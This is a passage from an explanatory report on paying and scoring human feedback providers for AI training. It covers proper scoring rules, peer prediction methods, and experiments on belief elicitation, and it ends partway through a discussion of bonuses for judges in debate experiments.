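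Rules that sometimes reward people for doing badly don't avoid the problem. The binarized scoring rule rewards failure whenever someone reports a chance of success below 50 percent. In a second experiment, with 196 students, Benoît and colleagues had some bet on finishing in the top half, some on finishing in the bottom half, and some on one or the other according to a coin toss. The average implied chance of finishing in the top half was between 66 and 68 percent in all three groups. The researchers conclude that people dislike being paid for failure about as much as they enjoy being paid for success. But they acknowledge that the results would look the same if nobody cared about control, so this conclusion depends on their first experiment.

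A developer could adapt the memory version by having providers bet on their own ability whichever option they choose. Suppose a provider has already judged a set of general comparisons and got 90 percent right. The developer offers her a choice between two ways to win $25:

- She wins if a randomly chosen answer from her tax work is right.
- She wins if a randomly chosen answer from her general work is right and she also wins a computer draw with an eight in nine chance.

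The bet on her general work has an 80 percent chance of winning (0.9 × 8/9), so she should choose the tax bet only if she expects to get more than 80 percent of the tax questions right. As with the binarized rule, her dislike of risk shouldn't affect the choice. These bets are harder to explain than a piece rate, and students in the original experiment had to pass a five-question quiz on the instructions before they could continue. The developer also can't offer the bets to anyone who got less than 80 percent right on the general work.

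### Looking skilled in front of other people

Providers may exaggerate to impress others even when they earn less by doing so. In *Image and Misreporting* (Ewers and Zimmermann, 2015), people reported higher self-assessments when they had to announce them to an audience. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ewers and Zimmermann, 2012), 143 people answered 20 general knowledge questions, then reported whether they had done better or worse than the average of an earlier group, earning €5 if they were correct. Some reported privately by computer, while others also had to stand up, give their names and announce their reports to everyone in the room.

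| Right answers out of 20 | Claimed to be above average, in private | Claimed to be above average, with an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 13 | 27% | 57% |
| 13 to 15 | 50% | 70% |
| More than 15 | 69% | 72% |
| Everyone | 48% | 68% |

The lowest scorers changed their reports most, as expected if people who privately thought they had done badly wanted to hide it. But each condition had fewer than 50 people, so the figures for the separate score ranges are imprecise. Benoît and colleagues cite an earlier experiment which found that making a task seem more important, which should also increase the wish to look competent, had no effect on people's reports.

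The participants seemed to understand that a modest report could hurt them. When the researchers asked whom they would hire if they ran a company, nobody in the audience condition chose a person who reported being below average. A broker is a more important audience for a provider than a room of strangers, and Ewers and Zimmermann expect the effect to be larger in such settings.

In a third condition, the experimenter told the audience whether each report was correct. Only 10 percent of the lowest scorers in this condition claimed to be above average, compared with 93 percent of the highest scorers. Public checking seems to have made reports from both groups more informative. The published version confirms that people exaggerated significantly more to an audience when nobody checked their reports.

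A developer can either hide self-assessments from the people a provider wants to impress or show those people the results too. Ewers and Zimmermann suggest double-blind procedures, which a developer could approximate by having software collect the forecasts and use them only to select tests and calculate pay. If project managers need to see the forecasts, the developer can show each one beside the score that followed, so that a provider won't impress them by forecasting 19 and then scoring 12.

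Providers should see the comparison too, though it may not change their minds. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) found that people interpreted new information with more bias when it concerned their own ability. Many preferred not to receive such information, especially if they lacked confidence. A developer should show scores to every provider automatically, since some of the people who most underestimate themselves might never ask.

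## Scoring reports against other people's answers

A developer without an answer key for its preference comparisons can use *peer prediction*, which replaces the key with other people's reports. The developer gives the same item to at least two providers and pays each according to how her report relates to the others'. Unlike self-consistency checks, peer prediction can expose a mistake that a provider makes every time, as long as her peers don't share it.

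### Why paying for agreement punishes experts

The simplest method, *output agreement*, pays a provider when her answer matches that of another provider chosen at random. Suppose a match pays a dollar. A tax lawyer is 95 percent sure that the law allows a certain deduction, but she knows that a popular website says it doesn't, so she expects only 30 percent of the other providers to say yes. She therefore expects to earn 30 cents by saying yes and 70 cents by saying no, even though she thinks "no" has only a 5 percent chance of being right.

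*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but experts know it is Maine. Experts who want to match their peers will say Florida too, and the developer will see near-unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

Output agreement rewards honesty when providers expect their own answer, whatever it is, to be the most common one among their peers. That expectation is reasonable for pairs with an obvious winner, but much less so for the difficult questions that developers hire experts to answer.

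### Scoring the prediction behind an answer

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed treating each answer as a forecast of what a peer will say and using a proper scoring rule to set the payment for that forecast. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) explains the idea using Brier's quadratic rule.

Suppose providers check a chatbot's medical answers for dangerous advice. Ninety percent of the answers are safe, and each provider's verdict is right 80 percent of the time. From these figures, the developer can calculate that a provider who thinks an answer is safe should expect a peer to say "safe" 78 percent of the time. One who thinks it is dangerous should still expect a peer to say "safe" 62 percent of the time, because false alarms are common. Under output agreement, she would therefore do best to say "safe" every time. Peer prediction works differently:

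1. The provider reports "safe" or "dangerous".
2. The developer converts her report into a forecast that a peer will say "safe", which is 78 percent if she said "safe" and 62 percent if she said "dangerous".
3. The developer compares the forecast with the peer's actual report and pays her by the quadratic rule.

With a dollar at stake, a provider who has noticed a danger expects 76 cents if she reports it and 73 cents if she says "safe". She earns more on average by reporting the danger, even though the peer will probably disagree with her.

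The developer must know how providers' verdicts are related, and providers must hold the same beliefs about this. Even then, the method guarantees only that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing her own reports while everyone else is honest. In another equilibrium, everyone says "safe" about everything, and each provider earns 95 cents an item, compared with an average of 81 cents when everyone is honest. This equilibrium is *uninformative* because the reports don't depend on the items.

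### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the developer to know how people's answers are related. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

log₂(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

so it scores above zero if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. (The average is a geometric mean.) People also lose points for inaccurate predictions.

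In the tax example, suppose the 30 percent who say yes know they are a minority and predict that 30 percent of people will say yes, while the 70 percent who say no predict that 10 percent will.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Points for the answer | Points for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 14% | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| No | 70% | 83% | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.48 |

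The lawyer now does better by giving her real answer. Prelec argues more generally that people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Each person should therefore expect her own answer to be surprisingly common. The argument assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the population and differ only in the evidence they have seen.

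Under these assumptions, the equilibrium in which everyone answers honestly pays the most. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question. A developer may show each pair of responses to only three people. Dasgupta and Ghosh add that a later version works with small groups, but that people can earn the maximum under it by all giving the same answer every time.

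The *peer truth serum* drops the prediction question. The developer announces how common it expects each answer to be, and pays for a match in inverse proportion to that expected frequency. If it expects 15 percent of people to say yes, the lawyer's expected pay is 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2 units for saying yes and 0.70 ÷ 0.85 = 0.82 units for saying no. Saying yes earns her more only because the developer expected that answer to be rare. If it had expected an even split, she would again earn more by saying no.

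### Subtracting agreement due to chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use people's answers to several items to separate real agreement from habit. In the simplest version of their rule, the developer does the following for each item:

1. It adds a point if the provider and a peer gave the same answer to an item they both judged.
2. It picks another item that only the provider judged and one that only the peer judged, and subtracts a point if those two answers match.

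The subtraction removes the agreement that would occur even if the two people were looking at different items. Two people who always say "safe" match on every item, but they also match across different items, so they score zero. Someone who clicks at random also averages zero.

Suppose each of two possible answers is right for half the items, and the provider and her peer have accuracies of *a* and *b*. They will match on a shared item with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and across different items half the time. The expected score is the difference,

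(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1) ÷ 2.

Two people who are each right 80 percent of the time give the same answer on 68 percent of shared items and score 0.18 on average. If one of them is right only 60 percent of the time, the average score falls to 0.06.

Scores also fall when one answer is usually right. If 90 percent of items are safe, two providers with 80 percent accuracy average only about 0.065, so a developer shouldn't compare scores from different mixes of items. In preference comparisons, the developer can easily balance the right answers by randomizing which response appears first.

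The rule assumes that there are two possible answers and that providers do at least as well as guessing. It also assumes that one person's mistakes don't make another's more likely, that the items are similar enough to measure chance agreement, and that providers don't know who their peers are. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that everyone working hard and reporting honestly is then an equilibrium, if the developer makes the points valuable enough to justify the effort. No other equilibrium leaves providers better off, though they would do equally well if everyone reversed every answer. If each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted person who reports honestly and does better than guessing, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium.

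However, the rule doesn't help the tax lawyer. If the items are balanced, she expects to score −0.2 (0.3 − 0.5) for her real answer and 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5) for the popular one. The proof assumes her verdict is all she knows about an item, but an expert may also know which items other people get wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that the guarantees of most peer prediction rules can fail when people know more than they report.

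### What average scores reveal about skill

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score rises steadily with a provider's accuracy, so her average over many items measures her skill. The table shows how often a provider will match her peers on balanced items and what her average score will be.

| Provider's accuracy | Matches with 80% accurate peers | Average score | Matches with 60% accurate peers | Average score |
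|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.06 | 52% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.12 | 54% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.18 | 56% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.24 | 58% | 0.08 |

A score of 0.06 could come from a weak provider with good peers or a good provider with weak peers, so the developer also needs to know how accurate the peers are. It can work this out from three people's scores with each other. If *s*<sub>12</sub> is the average score between persons 1 and 2, and so on, person 1's accuracy *a* satisfies

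(2*a* − 1)² = 2 × *s*<sub>12</sub> × *s*<sub>13</sub> ÷ *s*<sub>23</sub>.

If the three scores are 0.24, 0.08 and 0.06, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 2*a* − 1 is 0.8 and person 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The calculation fails if the three people share misconceptions, because it counts their shared mistakes as accuracy.

It is safer for the developer to give gold questions to only a few providers and score everyone else against those providers' answers. If a reference provider is right 90 percent of the time and matches someone on 74 percent of balanced items, that person's accuracy is about 80 percent.

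Scores from peers are noisier than scores from an answer key. For a provider who is right 80 percent of the time, a hundred comparisons with equally accurate peers estimate accuracy with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for a hundred gold questions. The developer therefore needs nearly four times as many items for the same precision. If the peers are right 60 percent of the time, the standard error is about 25 points, and the developer needs nearly 40 times as many items as with gold questions. This makes an expert hard to recognize in a pool of weak providers.

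With enough items, the developer can score a self-assessment against these results. If a provider forecasts that she will be right 85 percent of the time and her peers 80 percent, she is in effect forecasting that she will match them on 71 percent of balanced items. To discourage sandbagging, the developer should also pay enough for each match that a provider always loses more than she gains by deliberately mismatching.

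### Scoring confidence against an unreliable peer

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes surrogate scoring rules, which let a developer base a provider's pay on the confidence they state in a single answer. The rules use a peer's answer as an unreliable answer key and adjust the payments so that the peer's mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the peer is wrong with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. If a proper scoring rule would pay *R* for a right answer and *W* for a wrong one, the surrogate rule pays

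[(1 − *e*)*R* − *eW*] ÷ (1 − 2*e*) if the peer agrees, and

[(1 − *e*)*W* − *eR*] ÷ (1 − 2*e*) if the peer disagrees.

If a provider is 70 percent sure, the quadratic rule pays her *R* = 91 cents if she is right and *W* = 51 cents if she is wrong. If she is instead scored against a peer who is right 80 percent of the time, she gets about 104 cents when they agree and 38 cents when they disagree. When her answer is right, the peer agrees 80 percent of the time, so she averages 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 38 = 91 cents. When it is wrong, she averages 51 cents. A provider who cares about average pay therefore has the same reason to be honest as she would have with a perfect answer key.

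The price of this correction is more risk:

| Stated confidence | Perfect key: right / wrong | Peer right 80% of the time: agrees / disagrees | Peer right 60% of the time: agrees / disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75¢ / 75¢ | 75¢ / 75¢ | 75¢ / 75¢ |
| 70% | 91¢ / 51¢ | 104¢ / 38¢ | 171¢ / −29¢ |
| 90% | 99¢ / 19¢ | 126¢ / −8¢ | 259¢ / −141¢ |
| 100% | 100¢ / 0¢ | 133¢ / −33¢ | 300¢ / −200¢ |

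With the weaker peer, a provider who is certain and right still loses $2 on 40 percent of items. The developer would need to combine many items into one payment, and add a fixed amount to each score to avoid fines.

Liu and Chen estimate the peers' error rates from how often one person gives a particular answer, how often two people both give it, and how often three all give it. The developer must know which of the two answers is right more often, and the method fails if they are right equally often. For preference pairs in random order, the developer could instead use how often peers agree with each other. If they agree on 68 percent of pairs, they are right about 80 percent of the time.

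With enough people and items, Liu and Chen's method makes honesty the best choice even if others lie, provided each person treats all her items the same way. If everyone always gives the same answer, the calculation shows that the reports are uninformative, and nobody is paid.

Liu and Chen tested the scores on seven existing sets of human judgments, about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Their estimates of people's quadratic scores, made without the answer key, had typical errors between about 0.04 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For skin lesions, the method underestimated how often people were wrong. It estimated error rates of 13 percent when one answer was right and 29 percent when the other was, but the actual rates were 29 and 43 percent. The method assumes that people don't make the same mistakes as each other, and here they may have. When a developer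 underestimates the errors of a provider's peers in this way, the provider does best by understating their own confidence.

These tests show that the scores can measure the quality of judgments people have already made, but they don't show how people would behave if the scores determined their pay.

### Rules designed for bonuses and rankings

Under most peer prediction rules, honest answers maximize a provider's average score, but she may care about something else, such as reaching the score that earns a bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that she can then do better by being dishonest. Suppose a provider judges two items under a rule like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, and loses her job if she gets the lowest possible score. If she and her peer are each right 80 percent of the time on balanced items, honesty gives her a 5 percent chance of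 that score. She can eliminate that risk by giving the same answer to both items.

Zhang and colleagues look for rules that are *stochastically dominant truthful*. Under such a rule, if others are honest, a provider who is honest is at least as likely to reach any given score as she would be with any other strategy. She should then be honest whether she dislikes risk, wants a pass-or-fail bonus or cares only about her average score, as long as she prefers higher scores to lower ones.

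One way to do this is to turn the score into a chance of winning a single prize, as the binarized scoring rule does. But if the score is an average over 100 independent items, a single draw makes differences in effort about ten times harder to detect against the noise. Holding a separate draw for each small batch of items recovers part of this loss.

For items with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues propose *enforced agreement*. The developer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a provider says "safe" 70 times in 100 and the target is 50, the developer calculates her pay by randomly changing 20 of those answers to "dangerous" and then rewarding matches with a peer's answers. She gains nothing by overusing the popular answer, because the developer will change the excess. The method assumes that a peer is more likely to give an answer when the provider has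 privately reached the same one. For preference pairs shown in random order, the natural target is an even split.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 50 providers and 500 items, enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores produced a given level of effort with the smallest payments. *How Humans Help LLMs* favored linear pay over a bonus when there are many checks, but its model included providers who dislike risk. The simulated providers in Zhang and colleagues' work cared only about average pay and effort.

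Chen and colleagues study people who rank several responses. Their rule compares two people's rankings, adding a point for each pair of responses they order the same way and subtracting a point for each pair they order differently. Suppose a provider ranks four responses A, B, C, D and her peer ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so she scores 4.

The rule is stochastically dominant truthful if a provider who thinks A is better than B always thinks a peer is more likely to agree than disagree. Chen and colleagues prove that this condition holds in several standard models of ranking, even when some people are more accurate than others. It doesn't hold for an expert who knows most of her peers will prefer the wrong response.

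Everyone could also earn the maximum by ranking responses in the order they appear on the screen. Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each person, so that providers can't coordinate on position or exact wording. If they have no other way to coordinate, honest ranking pays more than any other shared strategy except completely reversing every ranking, which pays the same.

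In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, honest rankings earned more, as predicted. With real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, people's original rankings usually earned more than random ones, but not at every pay level. The more the researchers scrambled a ranking, the less it earned on average, so the score tracked the ranking's quality. The rule can also handle lists of favorites and broad tiers, but at least two people must judge each pair.

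### Shared shortcuts and copied answers

People can agree without coordinating if they all use the same shortcut. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which students grade essays. Half the essays are good, and a student who reads carefully judges quality correctly 70 percent of the time. Writing style is easier to check, and students judge it correctly 90 percent of the time. Everyone can measure length perfectly, but length is unrelated to quality.

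Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, two students score an average of 0.08 if both judge quality, 0.32 if both judge style, and 0.50 if both judge length. Students who use the most careless method, judging length, therefore score about six times as high as those who read carefully.

A student in this example can raise her average score from 0.08 to 0.096 by judging style instead of quality, even if everyone else judges quality. Good essays are usually well written, so her verdict on style matches the true quality 74 percent of the time, more often than her verdict on quality does. If everyone switches to judging style, they will all pass the polished essays with bad arguments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has this weakness too, and shuffling responses won't stop people from always choosing the longest.

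Copying from a chatbot creates the same problem. Two providers who copy the same chatbot always agree, so an ordinary peer prediction rule would give them an average score of 0.50 on balanced items, compared with 0.18 for two honest people who are each right 80 percent of the time.

A developer could counter this by running the chatbot on the same items and calculating chance agreement separately for each answer the chatbot gave. Among items where the chatbot chose A, the copiers always choose A, so they match as often on different items as on the same item and score zero. The honest pair still averages about 0.065 if the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time and they don't share its mistakes. This method applies a measure that Kong and Schoenebeck use, the information that two reports share beyond what a third signal already reveals.

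The method can miss copying from a different model, and it needs many more items because honest scores are so much lower. A score near zero also doesn't prove that someone copied, because guessing also produces a score near zero. The developer should use these scores to decide whom to retest under supervision, not whom to dismiss.

### Experiments with people

Researchers have proposed more than 25 rules of this kind, but evidence that they make people more truthful is limited and generally weak. In the most direct test, *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people on MTurk. Players imagined being children collecting sweets at a house that gave out two kinds in unknown proportions. Each player privately saw which kind she had received, then reported one of the two kinds to a clown, who paid her based on her report and the other players' reports.

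Most players played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. They earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. Under one of the payment rules Gao and colleagues describe, honest players would average 91 cents, but everyone would get $1.50 if they all claimed the first kind of sweet and $1.20 if they all claimed the second.

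When players could earn more by claiming the same sweet than by being honest, most learned to claim the same sweet. Gao and colleagues then tried rules under which this paid less than honesty or was no longer an equilibrium. These rules discouraged players from all making the same claim but didn't get them to be honest. In a comparison group of 411 people who played alone and weren't paid by peer prediction, most were consistently truthful. Peer prediction can therefore reduce honesty among people who would have been truthful without it.

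Coordination was easy for the players because they stayed in the same small group, saw summaries of earlier claims and read instructions that presented false claims as acceptable. Feedback providers usually don't know who else judged an item, and the developer can change their peers constantly. But providers can still agree on a simple strategy in a workers' forum, and they may work under the same rule for months. Telling the truth also took the players no effort, while a provider may have to read two long answers first, which is another reason to use a shortcut.

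Other studies found benefits. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested social and financial incentives on online workers doing a content analysis task. Workers were more accurate when they had a financial incentive and had to think about how their peers would respond. The two best conditions were the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with others, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Most of the other incentives had weak effects.

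The penalty's success suggests that the workers didn't need a sophisticated formula. Gao and colleagues also note that Shaw and colleagues used a description of the truth serum as their incentive and didn't set out to evaluate the rule itself. Telling people that someone will compare their answers may simply make them more careful. That could work well for tasks where careful workers tend to agree, but still discourage experts on questions that most people get wrong.

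*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that the peer truth serum corrected biases that MTurk workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80 percent. Collecting more answers can't remove a bias that everyone has. The typical improvement was presumably smaller, since 80 percent was the largest.

### What it takes to elicit skill

Most of these rules elicit providers' answers but not their assessments of their own skill. A provider who sincerely prefers the wrong response and says so has done all the rule requires. Her average score may show that she is weak, but only after she has done many items.

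The Bayesian truth serum can be applied to questions about people themselves. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Leslie John and others in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used the truth serum. People rarely have a reason to invent such admissions, so the higher rate probably reflects more honesty. A developer could ask providers whether they can judge tax questions and what share of other providers will say yes. But providers have a stronger motive to lie than psychologists in an anonymous survey, because lying might gain them $40 an hour. The developer would also have no independent evidence of whether any particular provider had told the truth.

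To score a provider's forecast of her own skill, a developer needs reference providers whose skill it has checked in some other way, and enough shared items to measure her accuracy against their answers. Without those reference providers, 20 people who learned the same tax myth would look like experts because their answers agree. For specialist work, the reference providers should be verified specialists, since agreeing with generalists may show only that a provider thinks like a generalist.

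Kong and Schoenebeck suggest also asking people what someone less informed would answer. They assume that experts can predict what beginners usually believe, but that beginners can't predict what experts will say. In the geography example, an expert can answer "Maine" and predict that less informed people will say "Florida", so she no longer has to hide her knowledge to show that she understands her peers.

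Their theoretical designs pay people more for the deeper kind of information. The developer must either know which kinds of answer reflect more expertise or have enough data to infer this. In the tax example, the developer could check the lawyer's own answer against those of verified lawyers, and her prediction against the generalists' answers. It should do this over many questions, because anyone can memorize one well-known mistake.

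## Whether people respond to the payments as theory predicts

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory may fail in practice if people don't notice that honesty pays more, or don't care about the difference. This is hard to test because researchers usually can't see what someone believes, so they can't tell whether a report is honest. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) avoided this problem by telling people a probability and asking them to report it.

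### Reporting a probability that people already know

The participants were students in a Pittsburgh laboratory, in groups of about 60. In each of ten rounds, they learned the chance, such as 3 in 10, that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one. They then reported that chance with a slider and could win $8 under the binarized rule, which turns a report's accuracy into a chance of winning a prize.

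The researchers told everyone that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. The table shows how often each group reported a probability other than the one they knew.

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
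| The same, plus a calculator that combined them into one overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of how the prize draw worked, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the statement that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Chances shown only after each round: rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Chances shown only after each round: rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

People who saw the full details made nearly twice as many false reports as people who saw none. Only 15 percent of those who saw the full details were truthful in every round, compared with 50 percent of those who saw none. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports the same 15 percent and an error rate above 40 percent.

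Clumsy use of the slider doesn't explain the result. False reports in the full-information group were off by an average of 17 percentage points. When the chance wasn't 50 percent, 41 percent of this group's reports were off by more than 5 points.

People who saw the details also erred more often toward 50 percent than away from it. When the true chance wasn't 50 percent, they moved their report toward 50 percent in 28 percent of cases and toward the nearer end of the scale in 17 percent. Without the details, only 6 percent of reports moved toward the middle.

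The numbers on the screen make this mistake tempting. Suppose the chance of red is 80 percent. Someone who reports 80 percent has a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 percent chance if it is blue. Reporting 70 percent changes these to 91 and 51 percent. This lowers her overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it looks better because she gains 15 points if the urn is blue and loses only 5 if it is red. Several participants explained afterward that they stayed at 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

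Danz and colleagues then removed the reporting task. They offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same odds as the binarized rule, and told them how likely each ticket was to count. Most people didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the first ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, 51 percent of people chose a pair with more equal odds than the best one, and 20 percent chose a pair with less equal odds. People seem to like protection against the unlikely outcome even when it lowers their overall chance of winning.

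The original quadratic rule, which pays in money, had a similar problem. In an online experiment with 60 people in each group, 39 percent of reports were false when people saw the details and 26 percent when they didn't. These figures again leave out cases where the true chance was 50 percent. Dislike of risk could explain the false reports under the quadratic rule, but measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who made false reports under either rule.

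### When the belief is about one's own skill

Feedback providers have to judge their own ability without being told the right answer in advance. Danz and colleagues tested a similar judgment in a second experiment, in which students added two-digit numbers and then estimated their chance of having come first in a group of four. Half the students saw the details of the binarized rule, and the other half were told only that accuracy paid.

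Without the details, men rated their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women with the same performance did. With the details, the gap was 4 points and could have been random. Other studies had found that men were more confident in this task, so the researchers think the details hid a real difference by leading men with high estimates to report something closer to the middle. The analysis covered only 142 students, and the researchers had no direct record of what anyone believed.

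If they are right, a developer could show providers a detailed payment table and conclude that the providers were well calibrated, when many were overconfident but hedging their reports. The two errors would cancel in the average without making any individual's report more informative.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward 50 percent. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it isn't evidence that other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to repeat the experiment with 140 people at a conference, but only 8 took part.

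Healy and Kagel ran a similar experiment with students at Ohio State University and got very different results. Participants had to give the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red, and the chance that a coin would land heads.

| Payment method | Correct on the jar (60%) | Correct on the coin (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binarized rule | 97% | 85% |
| Multiple price list | 92% | 92% |
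| Only told that honesty pays | 92% | 94% |

The experimenters also had people answer in pairs, and then read the messages that partners sent each other. If people were deliberately distorting their reports, they should have discussed it with their partners. By one count, 18 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule either experimented with the on-screen odds or gave an answer that differed from the belief they had stated, compared with 5 of 61 under the price list. Healy's later slides give lower counts for the binarized rule, with 10 pairs experimenting and only one giving an answer that differed from its stated belief. Much of this happened on questions where the pair had little idea of the answer. One pair, unsure how many students would know the capital of Australia, raised its estimate from 90 to 100 percent because the screen seemed to show better odds.

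Differences between the screens may explain some of the disagreement between the two laboratories. Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number, while those in Pittsburgh moved a slider and watched the odds change. Healy also suggests that the Pittsburgh screen showed the true probability too small. Neither explanation has been cleanly tested, because the experiments also differed in several other ways, including the strength of the payments.

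Both sets of results support keeping payment tables off the screen where people answer. Healy advises explaining the rule only in the instructions and telling people that answering truthfully maximizes their expected earnings. In an online follow-up with about 100 people per group, 95 percent passed a comprehension test when the details of the binarized rule appeared only in the instructions, compared with 86 percent when they also appeared on the answer screen.

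### Paying compared with simply asking

A developer could avoid these complications by asking for confidence without tying pay to the answer. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared this approach with two that do tie pay to the answer, using 470 MTurk workers. One group earned a flat 20 cents for each report. Another used the binarized rule, and a third used a method that works like the multiple price list without showing the whole list. The workers reported known probabilities, their confidence in their answers to a trivia quiz, and how well they thought other people had done.

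The three groups were equally accurate on average when reporting known probabilities. The flat fee took the least time, and the list-like method was the hardest to understand. Workers with less education were more accurate with either paid method than with the flat fee. Workers who were attentive and good with numbers did better under all three.

The methods differed more on the trivia questions. People paid a flat fee reported exactly 50 percent most often, and people paid under the binarized rule did so least often. Burdea and Woon interpret some reports of 50 percent as a way to avoid thinking, so paying for accuracy may have encouraged people to form an opinion. Forming an opinion is more relevant to feedback work than reporting a known probability, because a feedback provider has to work out how confident she is.

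A later study by the same researchers is less favorable to paying. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that people made larger errors under the binarized rule than with unpaid questions. The list-like method also reduced accuracy, though by less, and both methods took more time and effort than unpaid questions. Skill with probabilities helped people avoid errors under the list-like method but not under the binarized rule.

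Charness and colleagues also concluded in their review that unpaid questions seem to do as well as complicated payment rules. In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) compared unpaid questions with five paid methods in a two-player game and found no difference in accuracy. But the paid reports better predicted people's own actions, which suggests that people paid for accuracy were more likely to report the beliefs they acted on.

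Among the paid methods, the binarized rule still has some support. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed Hossain and Okui's finding that it performs better than the quadratic rule, though it could still do worse than a plain question.

Charness and colleagues suspect that simple payments would work better than both, although few studies have tested this. One simple method pays a fixed prize for guessing a number exactly. After a 20-question test, for example, a developer could offer $5 to anyone who correctly guesses her score. If a provider thinks she had an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, her best guess is 16. That guess has a 22 percent chance of being correct, so it is worth $1.09 on average, while claiming 20 would be worth only 6 cents. She should guess after finishing the test, when it is too late to sandbag.

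### Most of these experiments give nobody a reason to lie

The finding that people answer plain questions as accurately as questions that carry a payment doesn't carry over directly to AI training. Feedback providers may get better-paid work by sounding confident, whereas a student who reports the chance of drawing a red urn gains nothing by it.

The errors in these experiments may also differ from those a developer will see. Danz and colleagues' participants shifted their reports toward 50 percent to protect themselves, whereas a provider who wants a promotion will shift theirs toward 100 percent. The first tendency might offset some of the second, but a developer would have to test its own providers to know how much.

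Many people stay honest even when exaggerating would earn them more on average. Healy and Kagel gave 60 people the improper rule that rewards anyone who is better than guessing for claiming certainty, and didn't tell them which report was best. On the jar question, saying "100 percent" would have raised their chance of winning $8 from 52 to 60 percent. Nearly 90 percent still gave the honest answer, and two people said "100 percent".

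This honesty may not last through months of work. Healy cites a 1989 experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which people behaved similarly under proper and improper scoring rules in the early rounds but differently later. Participants in Danz and colleagues' study also changed their reports as they saw the results of earlier rounds. Feedback providers have more time to learn than participants in these experiments, can share what they learn, and have more to gain, as the false eligibility claims on MTurk showed.

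### Scoring people who judge debates

Some AI safety experiments resemble feedback work more closely. In a *debate*, two people or AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) stated a probability for each answer and could ask for more rounds of argument. The researchers used a strictly proper scoring rule that also accounted for how many times the judge had continued the debate. They ranked the judges on a leaderboard by average score and asked them to maximize it.

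Ranking people by score can weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose ten judges are each 70 percent sure of the same answer to a single question. If nine report 70 percent and one reports 100 percent, she has a 70 percent chance of coming first, since she outscores the others whenever the answer is right. Exaggerating gives less of an advantage over a long series of debates, so a developer that uses a leaderboard should base it on many answers.

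*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a money bonus for judges, who moved a slider to one of seven positions. In the simpler version, abstaining earned 15 cents, and the other positions paid as follows:

| Stated confidence | Bonus if right | Bonus if wrong | Pays best when the judge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 30¢ | −5¢ | 57% to 62% sure |
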